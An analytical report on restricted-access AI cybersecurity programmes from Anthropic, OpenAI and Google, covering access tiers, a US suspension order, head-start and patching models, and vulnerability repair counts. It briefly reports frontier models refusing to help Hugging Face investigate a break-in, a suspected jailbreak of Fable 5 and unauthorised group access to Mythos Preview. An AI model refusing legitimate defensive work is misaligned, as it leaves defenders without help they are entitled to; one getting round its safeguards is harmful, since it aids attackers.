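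| **Permitted work** | Defense: monitoring, incident response, malware analysis. Red Team: penetration testing and simulated attacks | Blue: finding flaws, code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches. Red: exploit work and security testing | Finding and fixing flaws, malware analysis, reverse engineering, authorised simulated attacks |
| **Main controls** | Identity checks, data retention, phishing-resistant logins | Identity checks, monitoring, legal attestations, hardware keys for individuals | Background checks, phishing-resistant logins, internal security teams only, records of employee use, no resale |

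The programmes are hard to compare by size because Google counts partner organisations, each of which may have one user or hundreds, while OpenAI's April figures cover individuals and teams.

### Whether narrow access needs a narrow model

All three programmes restrict who can use a general model, so limiting access doesn't require a specialised model. For example, Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is open only to approved users, are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). The company's verification tiers also all include the same main models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and moving up a tier changes what the classifiers block.

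OpenAI builds separate security versions of its models but recommends the general model to most defenders. When it set out its access levels in May, it argued that GPT-5.5 with adjusted safeguards could handle the vast majority of defensive work while keeping the model's broad strengths and safety. A team needs the security version only if its authorised work still runs into refusals, which happens mostly in penetration testing and simulated attacks.

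The test results support this advice. GPT-6 Cyber led its parent model by only a few points on most tests and costs twice as much. It also refuses fewer requests, so someone who stole an approved account could do more harm with it. The water utility would pay extra for exploit skills that it doesn't plan to use, and OpenAI would take on extra risk by supplying them.

OpenAI keeps a separate version partly because it can't switch off a model's trained refusals for one customer. Anthropic's programme mainly adjusts classifiers, which doesn't require a second model.

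Google began with a specialised model largely because of cost. It advertises Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber with CodeMender as doing the work at a fraction of the cost of running frontier models. It still offered its new frontier models to selected defenders before the public. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test on browser engines, according to *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026). GPT-6 Cyber scored 87.0%. Google and OpenAI ran their own tests, so the 1.2-point gap is weak evidence that Carbon is better, but Carbon reached a similar score without being a specialised model.

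By November, Google was offering Japanese agencies, banks and infrastructure operators a model called Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber, according to Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*. The name could mean that the model has had further security training, or just that it has fewer guardrails.

A narrow model would improve an access programme if it let the developer safely admit more people. For example, a developer might need only a light check before giving every water utility in the country a model that could search logs but was poor at writing exploits. No model in these three programmes is limited in that way. Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber comes closest to a narrow tool, but it finds vulnerabilities, so an attacker would want it too.

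### What governments have done

Governments first became involved as testers. In April, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US government's CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute to evaluate its skill and safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government, the UK institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards.

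Despite this testing, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A company that doesn't know its users' nationalities has few other ways to comply with such an order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationalities.

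The government didn't specify its concern in the letter. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5 that essentially amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had seen a demonstration that exposed a few minor, known flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if its description is accurate, the suspected attack looked like ordinary defensive work.

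Approved defenders also lost access to Mythos 5, even though they had little need to jailbreak the public version because Mythos 5 already had relaxed safeguards for vetted users.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reports that about two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations. On 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to customers the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had added new classifiers to block jailbreaks, Paubox reports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

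The government handled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol differently, by stepping in before the release. At its request, OpenAI began a preview on 26 June for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users. It agreed to the preview because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release while the two sides worked out a repeatable process. The preview ended with Sol's wider release in July.

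Both cases involved general models, and in both the government influenced who could use them. Defenders who rely on one restricted model therefore need a fallback, as Hugging Face did when frontier models refused to help investigate its break-in.

Early testing continues, but developers don't always include the same governments. In September, Anthropic reportedly left the UK institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

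### Insiders and stolen accounts

Critics of restricted access warn that a vetted employee could misuse the model or that someone could steal an approved account. The Next Web reported that outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They belonged to a private online group that looks for unreleased models. One member worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed where to find the model partly from information that others had leaked.

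Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had used the model continuously but not for cyberattacks, and that it still had access when the story came out. Anthropic told PYMNTS (*Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*) that it was investigating and had found no evidence of activity beyond its outside vendors' systems.

Better vetting of Glasswing partners would not have helped, because the group never applied to join. The programme had only about 50 partner organisations at the time, but its security also depended on contractors and vendors who were not partners.

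There are no public reports of an approved user attacking someone with a model from any of the three programmes. This is mildly encouraging, but such attacks could have happened without becoming publicly known, because the developers hold most of the usage records and a careful attacker with an approved account would look a lot like a penetration tester.

An incident becomes much more likely as a programme admits more organisations. Suppose each organisation has an independent 1% chance per year of someone misusing its access. The chance of at least one incident in a year is then about 40% with 50 organisations, 87% with 200, and more than 99% with 650. The 1% is invented, but a programme of Fairwind's size would need a far lower rate to expect a year without an incident.

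Developers try to make accounts harder to steal and misuse easier to notice. OpenAI has required hardware keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September. Google forbids partners to share access and requires them to track which employees use it. These measures should work well against stolen passwords but do less against an insider, who has a valid key and a plausible reason to ask for an exploit.

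Kale (2026), in *The waitlist is not the control*, argues that a vendor's approval doesn't make a business ready to use such a model. The water utility would still have to decide which employees may use the model, which systems the model may access and who reads its logs.

Monitoring also creates a new risk, because a developer that retains its users' requests may collect descriptions of unpatched flaws in the computer systems of banks, hospitals and power grids. Those descriptions would be very valuable to a thief. Defenders who can't share such material with an outside company may be better off running a small model on their own machines.

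### Small organisations and open-source maintainers

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security models. Glasswing included about 200 organisations at that point. Even if only 100,000 needed access, the programme would have reached about one in 500.

Choosing organisations by how many people an attack on them could affect is a sensible way to use scarce places, because a repair to an operating system protects everyone who installs it. But this method favours large companies that already have good security teams. The maintainer of a small program such as Tidegate may have nobody to help, even though a single flaw in the program could stop the pumps in dozens of towns.

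Individuals now have more ways to get access. Maintainers and independent researchers can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, though not for the tier that covers penetration testing. OpenAI accepts individuals in both Blue and Red. Fairwind mainly serves large institutions, but any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender with Google's public models.

The companies also offer help without giving out a restricted model. Anthropic (2026) launched a free service in October that regularly scans open-source projects with its strongest models. It also started a programme that sends engineers to organisations protecting power grids, water systems and transport. OpenAI's free scanning had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects by April. Google has funded 35 clinics that give free, hands-on security help to more than 1,250 US hospitals, school districts and local utilities.

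Scanning on a maintainer's behalf is a good compromise. The maintainer gets the findings, and the model's developer doesn't have to trust another user with it. But somebody still has to check the findings and write the patches, and a volunteer who gets a long list of flaws may need paid help more than a better scanner. Funding for such help is growing. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April. In August it announced a $35 million fund in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

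### Who counts as a defender

An AI company that runs an access programme decides which security firms get the best tools. Glasswing's first partners included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, so a start-up competing with them had to work without the model. The AI company may also have commercial reasons to favour its own customers. For instance, Google Cloud customers apply to Fairwind through their account team, and Google directs everyone else to sign up for Google Cloud first.

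OpenAI shares some of this concern. It wrote in April that it did not think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it wants to replace individual judgements with objective criteria such as identity checks, which it can increasingly automate. This should make admission fairer and faster, but identity checks will still admit some criminals who have genuine passports and exclude some honest researchers who prefer to work under a pseudonym.

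Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals from rejected applicants. For now, applicants go through Anthropic, and its own staff review complaints about blocked work, according to its September letter.

Government involvement doesn't necessarily make access fairer, because a government may exclude people by nationality. The June order treated an Australian analyst at a vetted hospital the same as an anonymous foreign hacker. People can also be excluded less formally. According to Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*, the Financial Times named 15 countries outside the United States in its account of Glasswing's June expansion. Most were US allies and none was in Africa or Latin America,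 though the list may not have been complete.

Anthropic says it intends to extend the programme to many more countries. Countries outside it already benefit when a partner fixes software used worldwide. A hospital in Kenya can install a Linux patch produced through Glasswing, but the programme does not help secure a records system that only Kenyan hospitals use.

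## How long a head start lasts and whether it becomes repairs

Vetted defenders who get a model early have a head start until attackers get an equivalent model. They benefit only if they use that time to repair flaws and install the repairs. The value of a head start therefore depends on how long it lasts and how long repairs take.

### A simple model

Suppose defenders know of 1,000 flaws on the first day of a head start, and each day they close a fixed fraction of those still open. A flaw counts as closed once the people who run the software have installed the repair. If closing a flaw takes τ days on average (τ is the Greek letter tau) and the head start lasts T days, then:

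share of known flaws closed = 1 − e^(−T/τ)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. If repairs take 90 days on average, defenders would fix about 16% of the flaws during a 16-day head start, leaving about 840 open to attackers. With a 180-day head start, they would fix about 86%, leaving about 140.

| Average time to close a flaw | 16-day head start | 90 days | 180 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
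| 30 days | 41% | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 90 days | 16% | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| 471 days | 3% | 17% | 32% | 54% |

These numbers are illustrative. Guo and colleagues cite 471 days as the average time hospitals take to install patches, and the other two averages are invented.

The formula leaves out flaws that defenders never find and systems that nobody updates. If defenders find half the flaws that attackers could later find, and 80% of systems eventually get updates, the 86% falls to 35%. The formula also does not account for patches helping attackers by showing them where the flaw was.

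The simple formula also overestimates repairs because it assumes defenders know all the flaws at the start. If they find the flaws steadily over the 180 days, they will have closed only 57% by the end. Repairs also happen in stages. If maintainers take 45 days on average to write a patch and users take another 45 to install it, the average total is still 90 days. But few flaws get through both stages in 16 days, so a head start of that length closes only about 5% of them, which is less than the simple formula predicts. A 180-day head start closes 91%.

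### From Mythos Preview to GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. On 30 April, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that it was already generally available. The public therefore waited at most 23 days for a comparable model. At an average of 90 days per repair, about 23% of known flaws could be closed in that time.

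The two models were close in the institute's first comparison. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Axios concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

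That conclusion may have been premature, because Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the 32-step attack in six of ten runs, against three of ten for GPT-5.5. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten runs. The difference between the two models on the 32-step attack could be chance, but the claim that GPT-5.5 had caught up applies only to the earlier version of Mythos.

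Even if the two models were equally skilled, attackers could not use all of GPT-5.5's abilities. The public version refused to write the React exploit that OpenAI's vetted defenders could get, so an attacker needed a jailbreak or an approved account. Three weeks is therefore a lower bound on defenders' head start over most attackers, and the head start was longer over anyone the safeguards stopped. The exceptions are people who gained access to the restricted model itself, such as the private online group that reached Mythos Preview on the day it was announced.

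Attackers can also do damage before they catch up with the best model. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) that capable mid-tier models already give malicious groups a real operational advantage. A head start with the best model therefore gives defenders extra time only for flaws that last year's models can't find.

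### When open-weight models catch up

The developer of an open-weight model can't enforce safeguards on other people's copies, so the release of a comparable open-weight model best marks the end of a head start.

In June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. Counted from the April launch, the head start would then last about 8 to 14 months. The early end of that range fell at the beginning of December 2026.

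OpenAI's president, Brockman, gave a shorter estimate in August. He said in *The Defender's Window* that companies had already released open-weight models whose security skill was only a few months behind the frontier. If "a few" means three to six, defenders who take 90 days per repair could close 63–86% of the flaws they know about at the start. Moonshot says Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, which fits Brockman's estimate.

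The two forecasts describe different events. Anthropic predicted when many companies would catch up, and the first open-weight model could arrive well before that. Neither company published a measurement of the lag. Both sell security tools, so they gain when customers feel they have little time.

A lag of a few months still leaves an attacker with a strong model. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks frontier models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. On that trend, a model three months behind the frontier could handle tasks about two thirds as long as the best model's. The difference may be larger, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than the trend predicted. AISI also limited how much text each model could process per task, which made the results comparable but understated what the newest models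 could do.

### What Glasswing found and what maintainers repaired

A flaw can go through five stages: it is found, confirmed as real, disclosed to the maintainers and patched, and then the patch is installed. Headlines usually give the number of flaws found, which is the largest of the five counts.

Anthropic reported that by 22 May, about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, had found 400 of them. Anthropic gave no total for how many the partners had fixed, but it mentioned signs of faster repair, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches.

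Anthropic's figures for open-source software are more useful because they cover almost every stage. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity.

| Stage | High or critical flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own rating | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
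| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |
| Installed | No count |

False alarms explain little of the drop. About 91% of the checked flaws were real, although only 62% deserved the rating the model had given them. If the rest were similar, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. People had not had time to check most of them, and Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 that it counted as confirmed. The 530 disclosed flaws include 175 that Anthropic passed on unchecked at the maintainers' request.

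Maintainers had patched 14% of the flaws disclosed to them. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. It also thought it had missed some patches released without a public notice. But it acknowledged that many maintainers were already overloaded and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

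Anthropic also says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only flaws already patched, which would be the quickest ones. Under the simple model, the average time to patch would be about 140 days if the 530 reports were three weeks old on average, and about 46 days if they were one week old. Anthropic didn't publish the ages, so these figures are only illustrations, but both are much longer than two weeks.

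The usual 90-day window is about four times as long as the 23 days between the Mythos announcement and Willison's post. A maintainer who met every normal deadline could still have been working on a patch when the public got a comparable model.

Organisations patch vulnerabilities faster when they own the code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Those flaws may have been less serious than the 530 in open-source projects, and Anthropic didn't say how many the product had found. But Anthropic's explanation is plausible, that a company can repair its own software straight away, while an open-source repair usually waits for a volunteer. Opus 4.7 was a general model that anyone could use, so these repairs didn't depend on restricted access.

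Firefox is the best example of a fast repair. Its developer, Mozilla, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Most of the fixes shipped in Firefox 150, released on 21 April. HEAL Security reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Few open-source projects have all three of Mozilla's advantages: early access to the model, its own security engineers, and software that updates itself on most users' machines.

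### OpenAI's Linux and Firefox campaigns

OpenAI ran a larger search in the autumn, this time on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated pipeline in which some agents look for suspicious code, others analyse it, and later stages confirm each flaw, judge whether an attacker could exploit it and write a patch. One run produced patches for 948 flaws that would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. It cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per flaw, according to *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026).

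Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. A working exploit leaves little doubt that a flaw is serious, so OpenAI had confirmed these 948 flaws more thoroughly than most.

Disclosure was much further behind. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that OpenAI had sent Linux developers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes, about a third as many as the 948 flaws it had exploited. In *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, Fadilpašić (2026) writes that a third of the flaws were under public discussion. These may be the 304 that OpenAI sent, because Linux developers do much of their work on open mailing lists that attackers can also read.

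That article's headline says the model "patched" nearly 1,000 flaws, but a model that writes a patch has only proposed a repair. A Linux maintainer must then review and accept it, a distributor such as Canonical must include it in an update, and an administrator must install the update. OpenAI writes that maintainers are moving quickly, but *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that they describe themselves as "completely overwhelmed".

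Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, moved to a two-week cycle for updates to its stable releases because AI tools were finding so many flaws, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). A patch finished at a random point in the cycle waits a week on average for the next update. That is a small part of a 90-day repair, so most of the remaining delay probably comes from reviewing patches and installing updates.

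OpenAI reported 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classified as high severity, and showed that 30 known flaws were more serious than people had thought. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI also sent suggested fixes and that Mozilla has begun distributing updates, so repairs have started but may not be complete. Bot Mutiny, citing another news site, reports that Mozilla credited OpenAI in its security advisory for Firefox 159.

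Eighty-one is a large number for a browser that had recently been searched thoroughly. Seven months earlier, Mozilla had fixed 180 high-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview. Some of the 81 may be in newer code, but the earlier search probably missed others that were already there in April. Defenders may therefore need to search again whenever a stronger model appears, and each time repair the flaws before attackers exploit them.

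### Patch the Planet

OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet in June to help open-source maintainers deal with security flaws after they are found. Security engineers check each finding before the maintainers see it, and also write patches and tests. When the project was announced, maintainers had already accepted 37 patches into their projects' code, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

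The project's public dashboard has since grown to 72 codebases. Its latest counts, published by Trail of Bits, are:

| Status | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2,055 | 100% |
| No patch yet | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written | 679 | 33% |
| Patch merged | 472 | 23% |

Maintainers have merged about 70% of the patches the project has written, and the other 207 are still open. Most of the backlog is reports without a patch. This is surprising for a programme that has some of the best models for writing patches, and it suggests that engineers are still short of time to check findings and prepare good repairs.

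The 23% probably understates how well the project is doing. Trail of Bits notes on an earlier copy of the dashboard that the total includes reports closed during checking. Those reports may never need a patch. The counts also give every flaw the same weight. In Scapy, a tool for studying network traffic, one listed flaw lets an attacker run code, while another only makes certain files slow to read. A project that merged its most serious repairs first could be much safer than 23% suggests.

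The dashboard's 23% and Glasswing's 14% shouldn't be used to rank the two programmes. Glasswing's figure covers only serious flaws and comes from an early stage of the project, while Patch the Planet had months longer and supplies the patches itself. Neither figure counts how many users have installed the repairs. If a maintainer merges a repair to Tidegate, the invented pump program, in June, a water utility may still be running the old version in December.

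### Whether faster discovery hurts defenders

Defenders could end up worse off if they find flaws much faster than they repair them. Anthropic describes the present as a risky period in which people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly.

The simple model leaves out part of the problem because it assumes that defenders repair more flaws per day when they know about more, which a volunteer can't do. Suppose Tidegate's maintainer can repair five flaws a week, or 130 in six months. If a scan finds 100 flaws, the maintainer can repair them all in that time, but if it finds 1,000, the maintainer can repair only 13% of them.

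The larger scan hasn't reduced the number of repairs, and the other 870 flaws existed before the scan. But sorting through 1,000 reports at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, more than six weeks of full-time work. Tidegate would also be worse off if the maintainer spent June on minor bugs while the missing length check remained unfixed. Bad reports make this worse. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that a convincing but wrong report takes almost no effort to produce with AI and a lot to check, although the reports had become much better by the time Mozilla used Mythos.

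Disclosure can do more direct harm, because a published patch points attackers to the flaw. Defenders lose little by publishing if attackers will soon run the same search with an equivalent model. But if attackers would probably never have found the flaw, a public patch may expose a hospital that takes a year to install it.

Attackers and defenders may also find partly different flaws, as Guo and colleagues argue, which makes it more likely that some disclosures create a new danger. Mosk found no sign of attackers exploiting the extra flaws that firms with Mythos Preview disclosed, but that could change once attackers have models that can turn a patch into an exploit within hours.

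OpenAI's Brockman argues that waiting won't keep flaws hidden, because attackers will soon be able to find old ones in many systems whatever defenders do. He also argues that the models that find flaws can sort and repair them. OpenAI considers it a mistake to produce more findings that people then have to check, so it wants its agents to confirm each flaw, write a small patch and a test, and show that the flaw can no longer be exploited. Brockman also expects AI to write safer code from the start and to prove mathematically that some programs lack certain flaws. *The defender’s window is closing* describes OpenAI's own version of this process, a "Defense Factory" that continuously finds, checks and repairs flaws.

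Brockman's example is his personal website, where GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. The site was simple, and its sole owner controlled every setting and could accept the risk of breaking it. A water utility has to test a change to its pump software before installing it, and may also need the supplier's approval. OpenAI's argument is convincing for organisations that can repair their own systems, but less so for those that depend on someone else's patch.

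Searching for flaws is most likely to do harm when developers send unsorted reports to people who can't act on them. Glasswing and Patch the Planet both reduce that harm by checking most findings before reporting them, and OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* acknowledges that discovery alone doesn't protect users. Stopping the search would help only if attackers stopped too, but slowing the reports to a rate that maintainers can handle, with the most serious flaws first, has little downside.

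### Whether specialisation changes the race

Specialised models could shorten the time to repair by making searches cheaper or writing patches automatically. Cheaper searches matter most to organisations that can't afford to scan at all. For other organisations, they speed up the finding of flaws, which is already fast. The Linux search cost $1,280 per flaw, far less than many firms would pay a person for a comparable finding, and disclosure still lagged well behind discovery.

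OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948 Linux flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 with the same harness. Sol is a generation older, so the gap is probably due in large part to Cyber's newer parent model rather than to specialisation.

Automatic patching is aimed at repair, a slower stage of the work. Some maintainers who took part in Patch the Planet praised patches that needed only minor changes. But someone still has to check that a repair doesn't break anything, since the agents' repairs often broke things in the matches run by Balassone and colleagues.

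Suppose, for example, that a repair takes 90 days on average: 10 to confirm and report the flaw, 20 to write and merge a patch, and 60 to install it. With a 90-day head start, the simple formula gives 63% of known flaws closed. If better models halve the time before installation, the average falls to 75 days and the share rises to 70%. If they halve the installation time instead, the average falls to 60 days and the share rises to 78%. A model that kept track of an organisation's machines, tested updates and scheduled them could therefore help more than a model that was better at finding flaws, and it would be less useful to attackers.

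Specialisation can also shorten the head start. When a developer publishes the weights of a small specialist model, attackers get it on the same day as defenders, so defenders gain no head start from it. This matters little while attackers have better open general models. The risk would be greater if a small model became as good as a frontier model at finding flaws, because a small model is easier to steal and can run on ordinary hardware.

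A restricted security version's lead over general models is too small to last. If the next generation improves on Astra by even a fraction of what Astra gained on Sol, a general model will overtake GPT-6 Cyber. The remaining head start will then depend on who can use that model and which requests it refuses.
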